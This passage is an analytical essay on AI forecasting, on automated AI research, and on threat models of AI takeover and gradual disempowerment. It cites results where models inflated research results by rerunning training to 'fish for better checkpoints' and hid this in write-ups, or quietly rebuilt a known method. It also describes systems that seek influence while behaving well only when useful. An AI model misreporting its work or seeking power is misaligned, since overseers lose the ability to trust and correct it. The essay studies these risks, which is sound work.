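Some forecasts were closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median respondent to one survey had predicted a top score of 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and the actual best score was 40.7%. The same survey's forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skill, was 20 points too low. *AI 2027*, which many readers thought extreme, predicted faster progress than occurred. In August its authors estimated that actual progress was at 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

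Todd gives three reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether this would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also tended to assume that scores would keep rising by the same few points, but on a steady exponential path a score that has gone from 2% to 4% will next reach 8%. Finally, he had expected a wider gap between hard problems with known answers, such as those in FrontierMath, and new insights.

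The last reason is close to the limited-evidence view, and it misled him about mathematics, where he had given AI only a 7% chance of solving a famous open problem by the end of 2027. But his scoring can't separate the effect of this belief from the effects of the other two mistakes, and he doesn't report how much other forecasters had discounted targeted results.

Most of the misses are also a poor test of the view. People who think benchmark scores are weak evidence of general capability have no reason to expect low scores, since laboratories can train models to do well on benchmarks. It would be much stronger evidence against the view if they had underestimated what AI could do at work nobody had trained it for. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. The revenue figures are evidence against the view because customers pay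 for usefulness, but customers also pay for targeted skills such as coding.

So the evidence cannot show whether discounting targeted results caused the underestimates. To find out, researchers would have to ask forecasters to record how much they updated on each targeted solution at the time, then later check whether those who updated least made the largest errors.

### AI research as a targeted skill

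Skill at AI research could affect timelines far more than any other targeted skill, because automated researchers could work on everything else. Laboratories have concentrated on programming and AI research, partly because they want AI to improve AI and partly because programs can check much of the work.

Automated AI researchers would change the forecast in both imagined worlds. If progress needs a new learning method, they might invent it. If progress comes from accumulating skills, they might write and test practice environments much faster than people can, which would remove the shortage of task writers. Skill at AI research could therefore produce general capability soon after it appears, even if it is weak evidence of general capability at the time.

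This may not happen quickly, for several reasons. Wiblin notes that programming is only part of AI research, and a shrinking part of what the staff do as AI takes it over. Anthropic looked at decisions its researchers later regretted and found that Claude Mythos would have suggested a better direction 64% of the time. Where the researchers thought they had chosen well, it did so only 20% of the time. AI judged the answers in both cases. Chips could also limit progress, because experiments need computing power however many researchers there are. One researcher told Wiblin that some tasks that took him a year during his doctorate would now take an afternoon, yet the field had advanced at about the same pace throughout.

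Public records of algorithms show little acceleration so far. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) compared the histories of seven optimisation problems, including how quickly people can train a small language model. By August, none showed a clear change of pace, unlike mathematics and the discovery of software flaws. But laboratories keep their best methods secret, so this result doesn't conflict with what METR saw inside Anthropic three months later.

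### Reed's reply

In *The Goodhart Singularity* (May 2026), Tom Reed accepts that AI may soon automate AI research but doesn't think the other skills would follow quickly. He argues that models become good at what they can practise, and that most jobs lack the material for practice. The web contains a vast amount of working code, but for most other work it contains only descriptions and advice. Reed compares training on these to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He also asks how far AI programming would have got if the internet had never existed, and thinks most other work is in that position now.

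A more efficient learner would not solve this, in Reed's view, because it still needs something to learn from. Nor would simulations. Automated researchers in a data centre would have no way to check whether a simulated election campaign resembled a real one. In a market, some of the facts that matter don't exist until customers have made their choices, so nobody could have collected them beforehand. He concludes that broad ability will come from putting AI to work throughout the economy, which is slow and expensive. A system that only improved itself against tests would become very good at the tests. (His title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.)

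Reed's argument is strongest against the idea that a closed data centre could master every profession within months. It's a weaker reason to expect long timelines, because AI companies already have paying customers in many industries, and some of those customers may share data.

Efficient learning would also matter a great deal after deployment. If a model needs 10,000 cases to learn how one insurer settles claims and gets 100 a week, learning takes about two years. If automated researchers found a way for it to learn from a hundredth as many, it would take a week. Reed doubts they could develop such a method without a varied set of real problems to test it on. But laboratories have many kinds of problems, even if they lack most of those found in the economy. GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar games in September also suggests that learning in one setting can carry over to another, at least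 where the rules are fixed.

A forecaster can put the disagreement into the two-world calculation. After the cheap targeted solution, the forecast with fast accumulation was 43%. If laboratories then automate AI research and this adds 20 percentage points to the ten-year chance in each world, the forecast rises to about 63%. If Reed is right and automation adds only five points, it rises to about 48%.

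### Can AI invent a training method?

All of this depends on AI research being a skill that models can master completely. Epoch AI tested one part of that skill directly (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The researchers chose a recent paper that the models had not seen. It introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method for models to teach themselves from their earlier mistakes. The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method to improve on, 3,000 hours of GPU time each, and no internet access. Each model had to come up with ideas, program them, run experiments and decide what to try next.

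Neither Sol nor Fable invented a method comparable to SDPO. Fable's method brought no real improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's achieved 35% of the gain that the human researchers had got from SDPO, but it made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of time. Sol's method also seemed to copy existing techniques.

Both models reported inflated results. They repeated nearly identical training runs, so that one was likely to look good by luck. Fable described the repeats in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. A laboratory that used such models as researchers would have to check every result, which would use up some of the time saved.

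Two newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the paper's method, which it did not disclose. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it too but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither fully matched the original, so the models had difficulty implementing a good idea as well as coming up with one.

This was one paper in one field, and the laboratories have stronger unreleased models. The result is also compatible with METR's finding, because a model that can't run a research project alone can still write the code, launch the experiments and save researchers a great deal of time. The test is evidence against the claim that AI could already replace those researchers, but it is weaker evidence about 2027, since its results may go out of date as quickly as the early ARC-AGI-3 scores did.

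Owen and Bye plan to expand the test and run it again. If a model matched a human paper it had not seen and described its own results honestly, that would be a better reason to shorten a timeline than another benchmark record. The result should count for less if labs had by then trained their models on thousands of similar rediscovery exercises. Even so, anyone who expects automated research to speed up everything else would have good reason to shorten their timelines, because that speedup only requires the skill to work on AI research.

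## Which threat models each view favours

Automated research could bring general capability closer, but a forecast of when it will arrive doesn't specify what would go wrong. A *threat model* is a step-by-step account of how AI could lead to catastrophe. In some, machines take over one kind of work after another for years before the catastrophe, while in others the year before it looks fairly ordinary. A targeted milestone can help a forecaster choose between two threat models only if it is more likely under one than the other.

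### Sudden takeover after a new learning method

Yudkowsky popularised a scenario in which a small team builds an AI that improves itself from unimpressive to superintelligent (far better than people at nearly everything) within months or even days. The AI has no concern for human welfare and takes control before anybody can respond. Many AI safety researchers now regard this scenario as very unlikely or already refuted, but Steven Byrnes defends most of it in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025).

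Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. He thinks the cortex, its outer layer, is more or less one learning algorithm running in about 100 million similar units. The design has to fit in a small genome, and it changed little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, yet people used it to invent farming, computers and rockets. Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack. He thinks companies make up for this with huge amounts of computing power and engineering.

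Byrnes illustrates the difference with industrial design. Economists tend to expect that people will have to do research and development to fit AI to a new field. Those who expect language models to become superintelligent think AI will do this work instead. Byrnes thinks nobody will have to do it, since a person who wants to become an industrial designer doesn't need anyone to redesign their brain first. He sees RL environments for each new skill as a sign that the industry is using the wrong method.

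He guesses that, with the right method, one gaming graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch. Getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take between zero and 30 person-years of work, and at most about two calendar years. This step could be short because a system that learned without imitation would have to work its way up from nothing, as AlphaZero did at chess. Most of the difficulty would come before it could do anything useful, and going from human level to far above it would be comparatively easy. Language models, by contrast, reach a useful level quickly by imitating human writing, then struggle to go beyond it.

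On this account, the new method passes no famous milestones until shortly before the catastrophe, and its developers may never release it as a product. Meanwhile, language models would keep passing milestones that have little to do with the danger. Yudkowsky's older version gives forecasters a bit more to look for, since he took AlphaGo Zero's simple, general parts as a sign of what was coming.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* is sceptical of such jumps. AI Impacts had verified only about five cases in the history of technology where a single advance matched more than ten years of earlier progress on a measure people cared about. Its researchers said they would take the argument from simplicity more seriously if there were strong reasons to think both that intelligence is unusually simple for an invention and that very simple inventions tend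 to cause jumps.

Byrnes concedes that jumps are rare and offers a few exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. The cortex is much stronger evidence for his view than the suitcases are. It shows that a compact learning method can exist, but it is much weaker evidence of how long engineers would spend with mediocre versions of it.

Byrnes also argued in 2025 that a simple idea about intelligence could have escaped notice, since nobody had solved the Riemann hypothesis despite a million-dollar prize. The comparison still has some force, because the hypothesis resisted mathematicians for more than 160 years. But, as Williams reported, Alpöge proved it in November 2026 with the help of Claude, a language model. That makes it harder to accept Byrnes's view that such models will help the search for a new learning method only in the way that a code library or a search engine does. Byrnes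 isn't sure their role matters, because the period that worries him starts after the discovery. It matters to forecasters, though, because if language models are likely to find the method, their milestones in mathematics and AI research are evidence about when a sudden takeover could happen.

### Takeover after one company automates its research

*AI 2027* describes a path from near-future AI agents to a misaligned superintelligence by the end of 2027. The economics newsletter writer Pethokoukis summarises its two endings. In one, a race between the United States and China produces a superintelligence that kills everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, a committee from the company and the government keeps control of the superintelligence and life becomes wonderful in almost every way, although the committee could use loyal AIs to hold on to power like a dictator.

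This threat model predicts that milestones in programming and AI research will come first, because companies aim at them, and that progress in everything else will speed up afterwards. Poor transfer in the early years is only weak evidence against it, because automated researchers might fix the problem later. The speedup METR found inside Anthropic is much stronger evidence for it, though Reed would still doubt that skill at AI research leads quickly to skill at everything else.

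Byrnes compares this path with his own by using a rough formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

speed of improvement = effort put into improving AI ÷ difficulty of improving it further

In *AI 2027*, progress gets steeply harder, but automated researchers increase the effort even faster. By Byrnes's account, they do the equivalent of millions of person-years of work between the first AI clearly relevant to AGI and superintelligence. He expects progress to be easy enough after a new discovery that an ordinary research team could get from one to the other. A takeover through automated research should therefore leave signs for years, at least inside the company, while the takeover Byrnes describes might leave almost none.

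### Drexler's AI services

Both of those stories end with a single powerful agent. Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that AI could become superhuman at every task without anyone building such an agent. He called this alternative *comprehensive AI services*. Rohin Shah's summary of the report defines a service as an AI system that does a particular task, produces a limited result, and works within fixed limits on time and resources. A superhuman translator would be one example. It might need extensive knowledge of history, engineering and psychology, but its job would end when the translation was finished, and it wouldn't need money or power.

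General capability would develop in roughly this way:

1. Developers automate parts of AI research, such as the search for better network designs.
2. As AI improves, it can take over more human tasks. The remaining tasks in AI research are human tasks too, so AI gradually takes over those as well, and research speeds up.
3. Developing an AI system becomes a service in its own right. It interprets a request, asks for clarification, suggests designs, builds and tests a system, and upgrades it after feedback from users.
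4. When somebody needs a task done that no existing service can do, the development service trains a new one or combines several old ones.

By the fourth step, the collection can take on any task that a single general agent could, even if no single service can. Drexler imagines all possible tasks as a floor and the services as tiles. A broad service is a large tile, and a gap is a service nobody has built yet. If software sends each request to the nearest suitable tile, users may feel they are dealing with one system. This is close to the accumulation view, with the addition that AI eventually builds the services.

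Drexler also separates learning from doing. A person learns a job by doing it, but a maker of self-driving cars can collect the experience of a thousand cars, train one system on all of it, and send the result to every car. The cars don't have to learn on the road. Companies can therefore test a finished service before they release it and keep it from changing afterwards.

He thought there would be little practical reason to build a single agent that modifies itself, because no one service needs every ability. Separate parts are also easier to test, and competing systems can check one another's work. But he did not think services would be safe by default. People could use them to do harm or to build dangerous agents, companies could sell addictive services that harmed their users, and connected services might start to behave like an agent without anybody intending it.

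His proposal also doesn't imply slow progress. Shah points out that automated research could still produce an intelligence explosion. The services that do basic research don't need a person to approve every step. Each improvement they make to the basic building blocks of AI can go into all the services, including the ones doing the research, so thousands of modest services could improve very fast together.

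Shah also doubted that services would keep their advantage. In deep learning, training one system on a whole task had repeatedly worked better than assembling a system from parts, so he expected services to come first and a general agent to outperform them later. Language models partly support his view, since one model can translate, write code and discuss a tax return. However, Drexler's more recent *Framework for a Hypercapable World* observes that leading AI systems increasingly combine several components, and that developers mostly use "agentic" software to organize particular tasks. The question is still open, because a company can build a very general model and then sell it as many limited products.

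Christiano's essay *What Failure Looks Like*, also from 2019, describes two ways a world full of useful AI systems might go wrong. In the first, people train AI on whatever they can measure, such as reported crimes or customer satisfaction. Those measures improve while the things people cared about get worse, and society gradually loses the ability to correct course. In the second, some systems learn to seek influence and behave well only while that helps them gain it. A war or a natural disaster could then cause many of them to fail at once, leaving people unable to take back control.

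Both failures come after a long series of targeted milestones, in which AI progresses faster on easily graded work than on everything else. Graders for strategy or management are hard to build, which counts against the accumulation view as a path to full automation but makes Christiano's first failure more plausible.

### Gradual disempowerment and misuse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose influence without any AI failing suddenly or seizing power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part. As AI replaces human effort, institutions have less reason to respond to human wishes, and people may find it hard to regain influence they have lost.

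This threat model predicts cheap, targeted solutions in ordinary jobs. It hardly matters whether a skill transfers, because a bookkeeper can lose her job to a system that does only bookkeeping. It would be more useful to know how many employers adopt each system and whether people remain in charge of important decisions.

Misuse depends even less on general capability. An AI that could guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen would be a serious threat even if it was bad at running a café. The limited-evidence view gives no reason to worry less about this threat, because it is only the claim that a targeted skill is weak evidence of *other* skills.

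The accumulation view makes misuse look somewhat more likely. If a few people can add a skill to a general model within weeks, a criminal group might be able to do the same with a model that anyone can download. This is a bigger worry for hacking than for biology, because a program can check whether an attack on a test computer worked, whereas checking a pathogen requires a laboratory.

| Threat model | What people would probably see first | What cheap solutions with little transfer suggest |
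|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover after a new method | Little from the new method, and perhaps many unrelated milestones | Very little, at least on Byrnes's version |
| Takeover after automated research | Fast progress in programming and AI research | Little, unless the skill is AI research |
| Failure across many services | Many useful systems, best at work that is easy to measure | Some support |
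| Gradual disempowerment | AI replacing people in one role after another | Some support, if employers adopt the systems |
| Misuse of one skill | A model that is good at something dangerous | Depends almost entirely on the skill |

### Updating on a run of cheap solutions

Suppose that in one year small teams cheaply reach ten different milestones, and that the models they train hardly improve at anything else. A forecaster estimates which of three routes a catastrophe would take if one happened. The three routes are a simplification, and all the numbers are illustrative.

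A hypothetical forecaster starts with 40% on sudden takeover, 30% on automated research and 30% on failure across many systems. The forecaster then sees a year in which AI milestones are reached through separate solutions with little transfer between them. The probability of such a year is 20% if sudden takeover is the right account, 40% if automated research is, and 60% if many-system failure is. The figure for sudden takeover is low because this version of the account assumes that a few general ideas produce most AI progress.

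Multiplying each starting probability by its likelihood gives 0.08, 0.12 and 0.18, which add up to 0.38. Dividing each by that total gives the new probabilities:

| | Before | Likelihood | After | After, if sudden takeover has a likelihood of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover | 40% | 0.2 | 21% | 40% |
| Automated research | 30% | 0.4 | 32% | 24% |
| Many-system failure | 30% | 0.6 | 47% | 36% |

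The last column is for a forecaster who agrees with Byrnes that nothing unusual has to happen before a sudden takeover. Ten cheap solutions are then about as likely as not, and the probability of sudden takeover stays at 40%, because the absence of warning signs is little evidence against a threat model that predicts none.

Byrnes might even want a likelihood above 0.5. He thinks language models lack the core of intelligence, so he should expect them to need separate training for each skill. With a likelihood of 0.6, the same year would *raise* the probability of sudden takeover from 40% to 44%.

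A version of the view that avoids the risk of losing support also gives up the chance of gaining it. Suppose the year had gone differently, perhaps because the models' new skills transferred widely. Each likelihood would then be 1 minus the old one. The version that gave the original outcome a likelihood of 0.2 would rise from 40% to 52%, because its risky prediction came true. The version that gave it 0.5 would stay at 40%. Supporters of that second version can't treat an uneventful decade as evidence for or against it.

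Byrnes does make some bold predictions elsewhere. He says that language models will never found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help, and that they won't become autonomous researchers in the way people are. If language models did either, his version of sudden takeover would lose a lot of support.

Even weaker evidence of this type would change the last column. Suppose language models speed up AI research a great deal, and the forecaster gives this a probability of 0.3 on Byrnes's account, 0.7 on the automated-research account and 0.4 on the many-system one. The probability of sudden takeover then falls from 40% to 28%, that of automated research rises from 24% to 39%, and that of many-system failure falls from 36% to 33%. Milestones in AI research are therefore more useful for distinguishing between these threat models than another ten successes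 in unrelated fields.

None of these figures is the probability of a catastrophe. A forecaster could lower the figure for sudden takeover from 40% to 21% and still think the total risk had risen, if the targeted solutions made the other two routes more likely.

### Why the views don't each come with a catastrophe

It is tempting to pair the limited-evidence view with a late, sudden catastrophe and the accumulation view with an earlier, gradual one. If targeted milestones say little about general capability, the missing ingredient may still be years away and then arrive all at once. If skills add up, the trouble should grow with them. As a first guess, this pairing isn't bad, but each half of it has important exceptions:

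| | Gradual danger | Sudden danger |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted solutions say little about general capability | Narrow systems replace workers, and institutions stop needing people | Somebody discovers a new learning method |
| Cheap solutions add up | Many systems spread, and people lose the ability to correct them | Somebody joins the skills in one agent, or AI takes over AI research |

The prediction that AGI will come late is the easiest part to drop, because if progress depends on one discovery, that discovery could come next year. In 2025 Byrnes put AGI probably 5 to 25 years away. Accumulation could also be slow, if each batch of skills takes as much work as the last.

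Skills that companies add separately can still end up in the same network, because a laboratory usually trains one model on spreadsheets, programming and everything else. Drexler's separate services might also be combined. Wei Dai, replying to Shah, asked why somebody wouldn't join a group of services into an agent as soon as they could. For example, one service might be a long-term planner that writes proposals for people to approve. A developer in a hurry could remove the approval step and send the plans straight to the machines that carry them out. The danger would then increase suddenly, even though every component had arrived gradually.

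A better way of dividing work among agents could have the same effect. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) describes a "patchwork" AGI made of agents that each fall short of general capability. To write a financial report, for example, one agent finds the company's filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses the trend, and a fourth assigns the work and combines the results. The change from a loose network to a patchwork AGI could be slow, as skills accumulate, or sudden, if somebody introduces a much better coordinator. It might also go unnoticed, since no single agent would have changed much.

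*Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a mathematical model of agents that share tasks and computing power. Better communication alone can tip the group into specialised roles, and tests of individual agents would miss this. But the effect depends on how good the agents are. Crude agents might split into a programmer and a reviewer, but not into anything like a whole organisation.

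Coordinating agents has been difficult in practice. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) cites research in which adding more agents brought roughly half the gain of letting one agent reason for longer. It also reports that OpenAI researchers who ran thousands of agents on open mathematical problems found it hard to get them to divide the work, because in training the agents tend to settle into working independently. This is some reassurance against a sudden patchwork AGI, though less than it may seem, because coordination is also a skill that developers can target.

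A jump can also come when an AI gains the last skill it needs for a job. AI Impacts considers the argument that a machine must reach a minimum standard at every part of a job before it can replace a person, and by then it will be far better than people at some parts. A self-driving car that is finally safe enough for all roads may already be much better than any driver at noticing bicycles. The reply is that people usually work alongside a machine and cover for its weaknesses, so the change is spread out over time. That seems right for most jobs, but it applies less well to an AI trying to act against people, because they would not deliberately cover for its weaknesses.

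Automated research is the most important exception because it can turn gradual gains in every field into sudden ones. Shah's point about services applies to the accumulation view as a whole. Suppose companies add 100 useful skills a year, and that rate doubles every year once AI does the research. After five years they would be adding 3,200 a year, without any new learning method or single impressive milestone.

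### Precautions that make sense under both views

Several threat models remain consistent with the evidence, so forecasters should be wary of plans that depend on only one. In the worked example, a plan that works only if danger builds up in public would be useless in 21% of the catastrophes under one set of numbers and 40% under the other.

Byrnes argues that researchers should work out how to give a brain-like AI good motives, and how to test one safely, while that approach to AI still looks irrelevant, because there will be no time once it looks relevant. Even if he is wrong, methods for containing a system that keeps learning would be useful for language models that learn on the job, which companies want to build.

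Evaluators should also test for dangerous skills one at a time, whatever they think of general capability. Asking only whether a model is an AGI would miss a narrow model that is excellent at hacking. Because a small team may be able to add a skill cheaply, it would help to test models after a few weeks of targeted training as well as at release. For models that anyone can download, the trained version is closer to what a determined criminal would have.

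Tests of single models aren't enough if the danger comes from groups of agents. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that teams of agents can do and individual agents can't, and watching for clusters of agents that keep working closely together. They would also keep markets of AI agents apart from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure, and add safeguards for each agent, human oversight and regulation, so that one failure doesn't defeat the whole system. These measures wouldn't stop an AI built in secret by a small team. But the same monitoring could reveal the failures Christiano describes and the loss of human control that Kulveit and colleagues describe, so it could be useful even if a patchwork AGI never appears.

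Stronger defences against cyberattacks and pandemics are useful against nearly every threat in the table, including human attackers. Drexler hoped people would have time to build such defences with superhuman AI services before anyone made a dangerous agent. Wei Dai objected that the agent could follow the services almost immediately, so it is sensible to start building these defences with existing AI. Byrnes doubts that any realistic preparation would stop a superintelligence that appeared within two years, so in his view the defences may only help against weaker systems.

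Other precautions depend much more on the threat model. Governments that monitor large data centres could notice a company automating its research, but Byrnes thinks tens of thousands of groups could train a superintelligence once they knew the new method, most of them without a large data centre. He also doubts that AI of the new kind could help solve its own alignment in time, because once it was good enough to help, turning it into a superintelligence would be easier than aligning it. AI help with safety is more promising under the automated-research threat model, because there may be a period when models can do useful research and people can still check it. Both precautions are worth having, but a government that relied on them alone would be assuming that the danger will come from large companies and with some warning.
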